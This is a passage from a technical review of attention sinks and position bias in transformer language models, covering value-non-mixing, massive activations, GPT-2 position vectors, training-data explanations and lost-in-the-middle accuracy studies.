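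Forcing a token in the middle of the text to attend only to itself created a sink there in all five models, and Kiya and colleagues got similar results at positions 8 and 32. The new sink was weaker than the first token's in every model except Mistral. At a stricter threshold of 0.5, only 1% of Llama-2's heads had a sink at token 16, while the share with a sink at the first token fell from 88% to 54%. The two tokens shared the attention that the first had previously received alone.

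Applying the change only in layers 1 to 3 produced 90% to 93% of the full sink rate, while applying it only in three middle or three late layers had no effect. In Pythia and Mistral, applying it in layer 1 alone was almost enough, but in Llama-2 this raised the rate only to 2.4%.

### An unmixed value vector

Kiya and colleagues attribute the effect to what attention adds to a token's state. For most tokens, this is an average of several different value vectors. For example, two value vectors of length 10 at right angles, weighted equally, average to a vector of length 7.1 that points between them. A token that attends only to itself gets its own value vector back unchanged, which Kiya and colleagues call value-non-mixing. Li, Tong and colleagues describe much the same asymmetry in untrained networks.

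A text made of one repeated token can be used to test the effect of mixing without changing the attention weights. All the value vectors are the same, so averaging them changes nothing and every position is unmixed. If a different token is inserted, the positions before it stay unmixed and those after it mix. Kiya and colleagues inserted the different token in first, second or third place. When it was first or second, only the first token was unmixed. When it was third, the first two tokens were unmixed.

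| Model | First-token sink rate, all tokens the same | Odd token 1st | Odd token 2nd | Odd token 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 77.5% | 79.6% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 77.4% | 80.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 15.5% | 15.7% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

A sink therefore needs an unmixed token and others that differ from it, because no key stands out when all the tokens are the same. The results with the odd token third also fit, since the first two tokens are then identical and unmixed and should split the attention. In Llama-2, the first token's sink rate at the 0.5 threshold fell from 65% with the odd token second to 8% with it third.

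The test worked poorly in Mistral and Pythia, probably in part because of text length. With 16 tokens and the odd token first, the sink rate was 66.8% in Mistral and 62.2% in Pythia, and it fell steadily in longer texts. To get an attention weight of 0.3, the first token's score needs a lead of about 1.9 points over 15 equal scores, or 3.3 points over 63. An unmixed value vector seems to give the first token a lead in every model, but in these two the lead is often too small for longer texts. The Pythia result is still hard to explain, because forcing self-only attention on ordinary text worked well there. Results in both models also depended heavily on which tokens the researchers picked.

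### From an unmixed state to a large score

An unmixed value vector doesn't by itself attract attention. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces the intermediate steps from that vector to concentrated attention, mainly in Llama and Qwen models. One step is a massive activation, a value in a token's hidden state that is far larger than the rest.

Because the first token attends only to itself, the attention step applies the same fixed matrix to its state in every prompt. In trained models, this matrix turns almost any token towards one particular direction, *s*. An early feed-forward step then responds strongly to that direction. It multiplies two projections of the state together, and for a few entries of the output both projections measure how far the normalised state *h* points along *s*. The output in such an entry is approximately

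$$\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2,$$

where λ is very large. Doubling the alignment quadruples the output, so a token that points along *s* gets enormous values and other tokens get almost none. The affected entries share the same *s*, which is why they grow together and keep nearly fixed ratios.

The residual connection carries these values through the network until late layers add roughly equal values of the opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, the values jump in the second layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the length of the first token's state vector rises from 1.1 at the input to 594 by layer 5, stays there through the middle layers and falls to 248 in the last (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*).

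Layer normalisation then removes most of the differences between such tokens. Suppose a state has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. Without the learned gain, RMSNorm turns the large entry into 63.9 and the others into 0.06. A different first word would change only the small entries, so the key would hardly change. A head can then learn queries that match this nearly constant key whatever the text is about, so the first token gets a high score from almost every query.

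Nearly any token in the first position can start the chain. When the researchers put each item in a model's vocabulary there, more than 98% developed massive activations in all seven models tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had barely changed during training. Full stops and newlines can also start the chain later in a text because they attend strongly to themselves in the early layers. That would explain Llama 2's second sink, at the first punctuation mark, though Kiya and colleagues leave open whether their account covers sinks that arise naturally inside a text.

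### Sinks without massive activations

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats massive activations as the origin of sinks. In Qwen3-4B, normalisation and the feed-forward step in layer 7 suddenly enlarge the first token's state, and sinks appear in the next layer. The model has no start marker, yet after layer 7 the first token's state pointed in nearly the same direction for different inputs. When the researchers masked some of the entries that normalisation amplifies most, the sinks weakened and accuracy rose slightly, for example from 53.8% to 54.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

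This is reasonable evidence that massive activations strengthen the sinks in a trained model. But a model trained differently can have either without the other. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and varied their design.

| Training setup | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, normalisation before each step | 46.0% | 3,818 |
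| Normalisation before and after each step | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, with input normalisation in attention only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each entry instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The model with the bounded function had the most sinks and still used the first token, despite very small activations. The model with the largest activations in the table had the fewest sinks. Massive activations are therefore one way to make the first key stand out. The standard design makes this easy, but models learn another way when it is blocked. The results from Mistral are also evidence against a single cause. When Kiya and colleagues moved the start marker to position 16, the sink there appeared in an earlier layer than the massive activation.

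### GPT-2 and its position vectors

Position matters much more in GPT-2, which uses learned position vectors. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel changed parts of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and ran it on 300 texts of 40 tokens. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token, over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

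| Change | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's own vector set to zero, position vector kept | 0.561 |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 0.017 |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| All feed-forward steps skipped | 0.283 |
| Three key-matrix columns at the massive activations set to zero | 0.367 |
| Three random key-matrix columns set to zero | 0.563 |

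The query bias is a learned vector *b* that GPT-2 adds to every query in a head. If $q_i$ is the query before this addition, the score becomes

$$(q_i + b)\cdot k_j = q_i \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j.$$

The second term is the same for every query, so a key aligned with *b* scores high for all of them. The first layer's feed-forward step turns the first position vector into massive activations in three entries, and the key matrices turn those entries into keys aligned with *b*. When Ran-Milo and colleagues exchanged the processed position signals of the first two positions, the first token's weight dropped to 0.035. Exchanging the raw position vectors at the same point left it at 0.557, so later layers depend on the processed signal.

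The third row of the table conflicts with a general version of the account by Kiya and colleagues. With the second position vector in place, GPT-2's first token could still attend only to itself and its value vector was as unmixed as before, but the sink almost disappeared. The repeated-word experiments described earlier show the same contrast, since GPT-2 kept its first-token spike and Llama-2 lost it.

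A model that receives a unique vector for the first position can identify that position without relying on unmixed values, whereas a RoPE model with no start marker has only those values to rely on. This difference would reconcile the two studies, although neither tested the other's kind of model. Ran-Milo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because sinks also occur in models without query biases, without position encodings or without feed-forward steps. If the mechanism does vary between models, a repair aimed at one component of a trained model may not work on another model.

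### Whether the sink belongs to the token or the position

Ruscio and colleagues argue that the sink is anchored to a token and that the first position doesn't matter in itself. For each position, they measured the highest average attention weight it received from any head in a layer. When they moved the start marker to position 8, the maximum there was 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral. When they instead replaced the marker with a random uncommon token, the maximum at the first position in Llama was below 0.05.

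Other figures in the same study fit this claim badly. With the marker at position 8, Llama's first position still had 0.59, although an ordinary token was now there. Qwen2.5-3B, which has no marker, reached 1.00 at the first position, which Ruscio and colleagues call a fallback. Mistral's reported figures are 0.27 with the marker in its usual place and "below 0.40" with the random token, which isn't evidence of a drop. The Llama result does conflict with the vocabulary test, in which almost any first token developed a massive activation. The models differ in size, and the choice of uncommon tokens may matter, but nobody has run both tests on the same model. Most of the evidence favours two separate triggers, the marker and the first position, with Mistral depending mainly on the marker.

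Ruscio and colleagues also dispute the view that the first token's state loses information about which token it is. In two heads of Qwen2.5-3B's layer 5, the first token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the head's output. Both findings can be true, because identity can explain most of the variation even when that variation is small.

They mainly examine how models with RoPE can tell absolute positions apart when the rotation depends only on distance. They fitted each head's scores with one free value for every distance, then measured how much adding absolute positions improved the fit. Absolute positions explained only 1.4 to 1.8% more of the variation on average, but 25 to 31% more for the first five query positions. Removing the causal mask reduced the average improvement to 9 to 35% of its original size.

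Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part that disappears to the softmax denominator, which sums over more tokens at later positions. But they fitted pre-softmax scores, which don't include the denominator, so the mask is more likely to act by changing the hidden states that the scores are computed from.

They attribute part of the remaining effect to the first token. When eight different prompts began with the same start marker, the marker's state at each layer was the same across all eight, because later tokens cannot affect it. Later tokens can therefore use it as a fixed reference point. Replacing the marker's initial vector reduced the remaining effect at early positions by 40%. However, they ran this test with the mask removed, so later tokens could affect the first token.

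### Language models without a causal mask

If the causal mask ties the sink to the beginning of the text, the sink should appear elsewhere in models without that mask. Masked diffusion language models, which fill in a row of placeholder tokens over many steps, let each token attend to every other. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) found sinks in three of these models, often in the middle or near the end of the text (*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*).

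In LLaDA-8B, the sinks tended to move right as the model filled in successive blocks, and nearly three quarters of them were whitespace and placeholder tokens. In Dream-7B, which its developers built from an ordinary left-to-right model, the sinks tended to move left. MMaDA-8B, whose training began from LLaDA, had few clear sinks, and those mostly stayed in place. Sinks can therefore move in a model without a causal mask, but they don't always do so.

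The diffusion models LLaDA and Dream also depend less on any one sink than Llama-3.1-8B, which has a causal mask. When Rulli and colleagues blocked attention to the strongest sink, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to 75% for LLaDA, from 82% to 79% for Dream, and from 85% to 2% for Llama. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers located each sink one step before blocking it, and in a diffusion model the sink may have moved by then.

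Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that the moving sinks, like the fixed ones, have short value vectors. Their average length in LLaDA is 2.4, against 7.6 for ordinary tokens. The researchers then gave small diffusion models an extra token that could attend only to itself while every other token could attend to it. A causal mask creates the same conditions for the first token. After training, the extra token received a large share of the attention in the middle layers.

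Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, rose from 35.2% to 48.9% with the extra token at the front and to 48.2% with it at the end. It still rose to 48.8% when Zhang and colleagues fixed the token's value vectors at zero, so the benefit didn't depend on any information in the token. The front and end results measure accuracy, not attention weights, so they are only indirect evidence that a sink forms equally well at either end of the text.

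## Training data as a cause of the two-ended preference

Training text could cause position bias by itself if the information a model needs tends to be near the beginning and end of what it reads. Researchers can't easily control where useful information appears in trillions of words, so most tests of this idea use small artificial tasks in which they choose where the answer goes.

### Answers placed first, last or anywhere

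Wu and colleagues used an item-label task, in which a network must find which of eight labelled items matches a query. The items belong to 2,048 classes that share 32 labels. The test sequences contain only new classes, so the network can't answer from memory and has to find the match in the prompt.

To measure a preference, the researchers put the same item in two places with different labels, then compared the network's accuracy when the first label counted as correct with its accuracy when the second did. A network that copies the first item's label 70% of the time and the last item's label 30% of the time would score 0.7 when the first label is correct and 0.3 when the last one is, a gap of 0.4 in favour of the first. They compared first with middle, first with last and middle with last, using 10,000 sequences per test, and averaged the results of five training runs.

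In the networks trained with the match equally likely to be at any position, the preference for earlier items grew with depth. It was mostly a preference for the first item, since the gap between the middle and last items was much smaller than the gap between the first and middle. None of these networks showed a U-shaped preference for both ends.

They also had a first-token sink, but the evidence for it is weak. The measure was the share of queries that gave a token more than 0.2 of their attention. In a 17-token prompt, the first token would score 24% even if every query spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it.

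The researchers then trained two-layer networks on sequences in which the match was always first or last, with equal probability. They varied the mask and the position encoding, which was either RoPE or the fixed sinusoidal encoding of the 2017 transformer.

| | No position encoding | Wave-shaped vectors or RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | no order to learn from | prefers both ends |
| Causal mask | prefers the beginning only | prefers both ends |

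Accuracy was U-shaped in networks with a position encoding, and slightly higher at the beginning than at the end. This happened with or without a causal mask, so biased data and a position encoding were enough to produce both preferences in this task. When the match was always first, always in the middle or always last, these networks learned to prefer that position, and only the data with answers at both ends produced a U.

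The networks with a causal mask and no position encoding favoured the beginning regardless of the training data. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence against the older idea that the mask lets a network reconstruct a position encoding, because such a network could have learned to favour any position. Their conclusion may hold only for very small networks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kim and colleagues trained without a position encoding gave higher scores to nearby tokens.

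### Recalling a list of 64 words

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, borrowed two tasks from research on human memory, where people recall the first and last words of a list best. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B from random weights on 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model must output the whole list in any order. In running span, it must output the last one to seven nouns, with the number set at random by a cue. The last noun is therefore in every answer, the seventh from the end is in one answer in seven, and the first 57 are in none. In a third version of the training, the models had to give both answers in turn.

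All three models recalled nearly the whole list in the first task, so primacy appeared mainly in the order of recall. The models tended to begin with the first noun in the list and work forwards. Training did not reward this order, because the researchers had shuffled the answers. The ideal prediction for the first noun recalled therefore gives each of the 64 nouns the same probability, about 1.6%. If a model outputs whichever noun it finds most probable, a tiny advantage for the first noun in the list would make every recall start there. The result is good evidence that these models lean towards the beginning, but it reveals little about how strongly.

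Training models to recall the last few nouns produced recency, which the task rewarded. After training on both tasks, the two GPT-2 models showed a U-shaped accuracy curve when they recalled the whole list. Llama-3.2-1B stayed almost perfect, but now started recalling from either end. Salvatore and colleagues link this to the model's size, though Llama also differs from GPT-2 in design, including its use of RoPE.

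A task closer to next-word prediction gave similar results. The models read 64 random symbols, then saw a stretch of the same list followed by blanks to fill in. When half of the questions came from anywhere in the list and half mostly from its end, both GPT-2 models showed a clear U-shaped curve and Llama showed a much shallower one.

Primacy is a surprising result of a task that weights every noun equally. The researchers suspected that the models' left-to-right design caused it, so they trained two other designs on whole-list recall. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and carries a running summary forward, had strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets every item attend to every other, had a flat recall curve and was about equally likely to begin recall at any position. This fits their explanation, but they tested only one network of each kind, and both differ from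 GPT-2 in many other ways.

### Disrupting the layers that contain sinks

To test whether attention sinks cause the primacy effect, Salvatore and colleagues applied dropout, which randomly sets values to zero, to entire attention layers of the trained models. They chose the layers where the average weight on the first token exceeded 0.8, a much stricter threshold than the usual 0.3.

| Training task | GPT-2 Small and Large | Llama-3.2-1B | Drop in average recall |
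|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | largest loss at the first item, some loss everywhere | small loss near the beginning | significant |
| Last one to seven items | little change | little change | not significant |
| Both | U disappears, loss across the list | loss near the beginning only | significant |

The significance tests were paired t-tests (p < 0.05). The GPT-2 models showed the same pattern on the fill-in-the-blank task, with significant losses when questions came from the whole list and none when they came mostly from the end. Llama showed no significant loss when the questions were spread evenly.

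Disrupting these layers therefore removed primacy but left recall of recent items intact. It is less clear that the sink was responsible, because a layer with a sink also contains heads that retrieve nouns from the list, and recalling 64 nouns probably needs more of those heads than recalling seven. A further test on GPT-2 Small partly addresses this objection. Disrupting attention at one position in the middle of the list harmed recall of only that item and its neighbours, whereas disrupting it at the first position harmed recall of the whole list. But a loss across the whole list also means that the sink did more than favour early items. The attention it had absorbed would shift to other tokens, which could spoil the output of every head that relied on the sink.

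Both sets of experiments measure answers, so their U-shaped curves describe accuracy or preference. Neither study reports how a trained network divided its attention between the ends of the prompt and the middle.

### How far back the next word depends

Wu and colleagues leave open whether natural language has the kind of positional structure they built into their data. There is good evidence that it does for recency. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much preceding text three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters needed to predict the next token. The researchers hid everything except the last 32 tokens, then uncovered more in steps until the model predicted the correct token with a clear lead over its second choice. In government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of up to 7,000 tokens, 75% to 80% of the predictions needed no more than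 the last 96 tokens.

The models' own bias can't explain this result, because only correct predictions counted, so the nearby text must have contained enough information. A bigger problem is that Vakilian and colleagues counted only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, which leaves out many hard ones. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that content words and the first token of each word gain most from distant text, and these are often the harder tokens.

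The skew towards short contexts was milder in a stricter test, where Vakilian and colleagues measured how much text a model needs to reproduce its full set of next-token probabilities. At the strictest setting, many predictions needed either very little text or nearly all of it, mostly in the shorter documents. The researchers revealed the text from the end backwards, so a prediction that needs nearly all of it depends on something close to the beginning. The cause could be useful information in the opening or the trained model's dependence on its usual first tokens.

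*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) calculated the mutual information between pairs of characters by counting them directly in text, without using a trained model. Mutual information is how much knowing one character reduces uncertainty about the other. In English web pages and Wikipedia articles, it was high within 5 to 10 characters, then fell to a small remainder that extended over thousands of characters. In the web pages, this remainder was roughly proportional to $d^{-0.12}$, where *d* is the distance between the characters, so increasing the distance tenfold reduced it by only about a quarter.

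Such pairwise counts miss some of the dependence on distant text. *L²M* (2025) argues that they can't capture cases where several tokens matter jointly. Scheibner and colleagues found a sign of this longer dependence when they used language models to predict the text. The average error kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, although it levelled off much earlier in poetry. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained, short-range predictions nearly reached their final quality early in training, while long-range ones improved much more slowly.

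Training on such text strongly encourages a model to learn a preference for nearby tokens, and to learn it first. These measurements don't explain a preference for the first tokens. They all depend on the distance back from the predicted word, so they can't show whether the opening of a document matters more than other text equally far away.

### Informative openings

The evidence about openings comes mostly from news. For *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), annotators read 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and marked the most important sentences. Nearly 60% of the important information was in the first third of an article, about 25% in the second and 15% in the last. Journalists learn to write this way, in a structure called the "inverted pyramid". *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (2019) reports that summarisation systems rely too much on this pattern, which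 makes their summaries worse.

*Earlier Isn't Always Better* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2019) compared nine collections of documents with their summaries and found a substantial position bias in news but not in academic papers or meeting minutes. The distribution in the news sample also falls steadily from beginning to end, so training on it alone would produce a preference for openings rather than for both ends.

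Question-answering data show the same tendency. *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (2021) finds that answers in MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with matching passages, are strongly concentrated in early positions. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) finds a similar but weaker pattern in the 92,749 answerable questions of SQuAD v2, where many answers also come later. Both datasets record where annotators found answers in short passages, so they are only indirect evidence of where useful information lies in the long texts used for pretraining.

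Informative openings also can't explain the attention sink. When Gu and colleagues made the first token of every training text random, the sink at that token became stronger. Informative openings might explain why attention rises over the whole first document in a prompt, but none of these studies tested this by measuring attention.

### Where instruction data puts the task

After pretraining, developers fine-tune most models on instructions and responses. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, An, Ma and colleagues (2024) suggest that this stage teaches primacy because the system message, which strongly shapes the response, usually comes first. They suggest that pretraining teaches recency, for the reasons above. This is plausible, but they don't count how often instruction data puts the task at the beginning or the end, and no one seems to have published a count.

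The placement of an instruction affects what a model learns. *Sample Design Engineering* (2024) compares fine-tuning a Llama-2 chat model on 500 examples with the instruction before the text and after it. Agreement with the correct labels was slightly higher with the instruction first, at 0.814 against 0.809 on one dataset and 0.708 against 0.688 on another. When the model was trained on the first dataset and tested on the second, agreement was slightly higher with the instruction last, at 0.524 against 0.512. In an attention map for one customer review, the tokens nearest the instruction usually had the largest weights linked to it. This effect of distance from the instruction is small, and one review isn't enough to show how general it is.

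An and colleagues tested their idea by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct on questions about long texts. They made each text by joining unrelated 128-token passages into 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with the relevant passage or passages in random places. About 1.4 million such examples made up four fifths of the training data. In recall tests on texts of about 32,000 tokens, the gap between the best and worst positions fell from 56.2 to 13.9 points, averaged over documents, code and database entries, and the average score rose from 47.3 to 85.9.

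So suitable training data can remove most of a position bias in accuracy, whatever caused it. The experiment can't show that unsuitable data created the bias, because no comparison model was trained on equally long texts with the answers only at the ends. Without that comparison, practice on long texts could also account for part of the gain.

Changing the mask while keeping the training data fixed also alters attention. Pei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the same agent transcripts with ordinary fine-tuning and with their own method, which lets prompt tokens attend to one another in both directions and adds a short adaptation step for each example. With their method, attention to the system prompt, user messages and tool outputs rose from 13.5% to 41.4%, and the share on the sink fell by a factor of 529. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning reinforces the original pattern because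 a model that barely attends to the middle receives little training signal from it. Their comparison supports a role for the mask more than one for the data.

### Retraining on different answer positions

The best-controlled test so far of the training data's effect is a study of search, *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026). Yu, Han and Park fine-tuned eight pretrained models, four of them decoders, as dense retrievers, which turn questions and documents into vectors and rank documents by how similar their vectors are to the question's. A language model wrote questions that only the first, middle or last third of a Wikipedia article could answer, and three separate ranking models had to agree on which third that was. Each retriever was then trained on about 41,000 examples whose answers were all in the first third, all in the middle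 third, all in the last third, or spread evenly across all three.

In all eight models, retrieval was best for answers in the position that the training data had favoured. For Qwen3-0.6B, the ranking score for answers in the first 100 characters of a passage was 0.672 after training on early answers and 0.415 after training on late ones. For answers beyond the first 500 characters, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702, respectively. The table gives the relative drop from each decoder's best answer position to its worst, where 0 means the answer's position makes no difference.

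| Decoder | Position encoding | Trained on early answers | Middle answers | Late answers | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | learned vectors | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM-560M | ALiBi | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | none | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RoPE | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

BLOOM learned to favour early text even though ALiBi penalises attention to distant tokens. TinyLlama has no position encoding, yet it learned to favour late answers. The two-layer networks that Wu and colleagues trained with only a causal mask did not. Yu and colleagues point out that even without a position encoding, the mask, the padding and the use of the last token's state as the document's vector carry information about position. When they removed the position vectors from BERT, which has no causal mask, skewed training data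 no longer produced a preference for either end.

Training data could also reverse an existing preference. Before fine-tuning, removing the last third of a document changed Qwen3-0.6B's document vector by 0.102, and removing the first third changed it by 0.014. After fine-tuning on examples with answers early in the document, removing the last third changed the vector by 0.029, and removing the first third changed it by 0.257.

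This is strong evidence that data can set the direction of a position bias across very different designs. However, it concerns document vectors and search rankings, and a retriever's training rewards any feature that separates right documents from wrong ones, including position. Next-word prediction may not reward position as directly.

No published study appears to have isolated this cause at full scale by pretraining a large decoder on text with an altered positional structure and measuring its attention to both ends of a prompt. Chowdhury measured a U-shaped pattern of cumulative influence in untrained networks, which limits how much of the preference such a study could attribute to training data. Shuffling the paragraphs of every training document would test whether informative openings matter, because it would move them while leaving most sentences intact. The contribution of nearby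 words would be much harder to isolate, because removing their predictive value would also remove most of the text's linguistic structure.

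## Whether the attention pattern explains missed information in the middle

Nelson Liu and colleagues made the lost-in-the-middle effect widely known in 2023, in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*. In the version of their test that most later studies copy, each prompt contains 20 documents, and the only one with the answer comes first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or twentieth. A response counts as correct if it contains the expected answer. The test has 2,655 questions, with prompts of about 6,000 tokens. For GPT-3.5, moving the answer to the middle could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

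Hsieh and colleagues linked this drop to the U-shaped attention curve in 2024, but they wrote that the correlation between attention weights and what a model generates is "not necessarily causal". Many papers since then have treated the link as settled. If attention does cause the drop, the accuracy curve should broadly follow the attention curve, and changing the attention curve should change accuracy.

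### Accuracy by position since 2025

The 2023 scores are weak evidence about recent models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., October 2026) repeated the 20-document test on eight models, from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion, using 500 questions in each of four languages. For six of these models, the table gives the gap in percentage points between the scores at the best and worst answer positions.

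| Model | Average | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Most of the models still had a shallow U-shaped accuracy curve. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the bias shrinks as models grow. The smallest model and GPT-5.2 fit that conclusion, but the models between them show no clear trend, since Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4 have the same average. The smallest gaps may also be partly noise. Even an unbiased model would have some gap between the best and worst of its five scores by chance, and a gap of 2.1 points is only about ten questions out of 500.

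Better models also can't explain the whole fall from 20 points to two or three. Liu and colleagues filled the prompt with documents that a search system had rated as relevant to the question, while Li, Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random from the same dataset, which made them much easier to rule out.

The curves became even flatter when the two DeepSeek models used their thinking mode, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. To find out why, Li, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. In about 25 of them, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In about 18, it had cited documents but omitted the most relevant one. They found no clear reason for the rest.

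Thinking mode does not change the causal mask, the residual connections or the position encoding. If those features produce a U-shaped attention curve, they presumably still do so while the model reasons, yet the accuracy curve is nearly flat. One likely reason is that when the model writes down what a document says, it puts a copy near the end of the text, where later tokens easily attend to it. The researchers did not measure attention, so this is a guess.

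The shape also depends on the task. On multiple-choice questions, the same models generally did best when the correct option came first, and their performance did not rise at the end. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's scores for its best and worst option positions differed by 56.9 points, but this gap fell to 5.5 when the examples included reasoning.

### Longer prompts and other languages

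Studies of very long prompts have often failed to find the effect. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because researchers compared models at the same number of tokens. Veseli and colleagues instead measured length as a fraction of the context window, the longest input a model accepts. They tested six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters and windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They put a few relevant sentences at the beginning, middle or end of filler text that took up between 6% and 100% of the window.

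The effect was measured by adding the amounts by which accuracy for information at the beginning and at the end exceeded accuracy for information in the middle. It counted as zero unless both ends did better. The effect was largest when the prompt filled about a quarter of the window for questions that needed reasoning, and about 38% for questions that only needed a fact from the text. It declined sharply once the prompt filled more than half the window. Accuracy held steady for information at the end, but for information at the beginning it fell to the level of the middle or below. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best on information at the end, worse on the middle and worst on the beginning.

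So a U-shaped accuracy curve can turn into a slope as the prompt grows. Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may have been pretrained mostly on short texts, or that short texts contain more of the positional patterns from which models learn the U shape. They did not measure attention, so it is unclear whether the preference for early documents also weakened in the attention weights.

Each reasoning question in the study came with a simpler question about one of the facts it depended on. Llama-3.1-70B got 76% of the reasoning questions right when it had answered the simpler question correctly, and 42% when it had not. After a correct simple answer, the accuracy of some models hardly varied with position. This suggests that position mostly affects whether a model finds the fact, which is the step where attention should matter, rather than how it uses the fact afterwards.

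The evidence is a little weaker than it looks. The questions are true-or-false, so a model that missed the fact and guessed should get about half of the reasoning questions right, but four of the six models scored only 35% to 42%. Both questions in a pair have the same correct answer, so a model that tends to answer "true" would fail both when that answer is "false", whether or not it had found the fact.

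Models also differ in which end they favour. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct in English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese, with 2,000 questions per language and 5, 10 or 15 passages in the prompt. The bias depended mainly on the model and less on the language, and Qwen2.5 favoured passages late in the prompt. Yi and colleagues had found U-shaped attention over documents in Qwen2.5-7B. If accuracy followed that curve, the model should have had an advantage at both ends. The two studies used different prompts, so the mismatch is worth testing but doesn't refute the attention explanation.

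Menschikov and colleagues also tried marking the relevant passage for the models by giving it a score of 1 and every other passage a score of 0. This lowered accuracy in all five languages.

### How attention can dip without costing accuracy

A model can attend less to the middle of a prompt and still answer correctly, as long as the right document gets more attention than the other documents. Suppose a head's attention to a document equals the document's relevance times a position factor of 1 at the ends of the prompt and 0.6 in the middle. These numbers are invented, but Yu, Jiang and colleagues measured roughly this pattern in Mistral-7B.

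| Other documents | Right document, at an end | Right document, in the middle | Best rival, at an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Closely related | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The attention curve is equally U-shaped whether the other documents are random or closely related to the right one. When they are random, the right document outweighs them wherever it is, so accuracy is the same at every position. When they are closely related, they outweigh the right document if it is in the middle, and accuracy drops there. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found a deep U in accuracy and Li, Li and colleagues found a shallow one.

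In baseline runs by Qiang and colleagues, Qwen1.5-7B was right at least 98% of the time at every position when it had to return the value for one key in a list of 50 key-value pairs. When it answered questions from 20 documents, its accuracy was 73.2% with the answer in the first document and about 56% with the answer in the middle. A key exactly matches only one pair, so there is hardly any competition, whereas several documents can resemble a question.

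An attention sink at the first token need not take anything from the middle in particular. *ZeroTuning* (2025) makes the point with some simple algebra. Let $a_0$ be the weight on the first token and $a_i$ the weight on any other. If the first token's weight is multiplied by γ, and all the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1, every other token's weight becomes

$$a_i' = \frac{a_i}{\gamma a_0 + 1 - a_0}.$$

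The softmax denominator is the same for every token, so a sink on the first token shrinks the other tokens' weights without changing their proportions. If the first token has a weight of 0.6 and two documents have 0.3 and 0.1, removing the sink gives the documents 0.75 and 0.25, which is still a ratio of three to one. Within one head, a sink therefore can't by itself create a dip in attention to the middle documents.

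The theories of cumulative influence don't bridge the gap either. As noted earlier, Herasimchyk and colleagues and Chowdhury do not derive accuracy from influence.

### Scaling the weight on the initial token

Several researchers have changed attention in trained models and measured the effect on answers. Subtracting a dummy document's attention, as described earlier, raised accuracy in the middle but usually at the ends as well.

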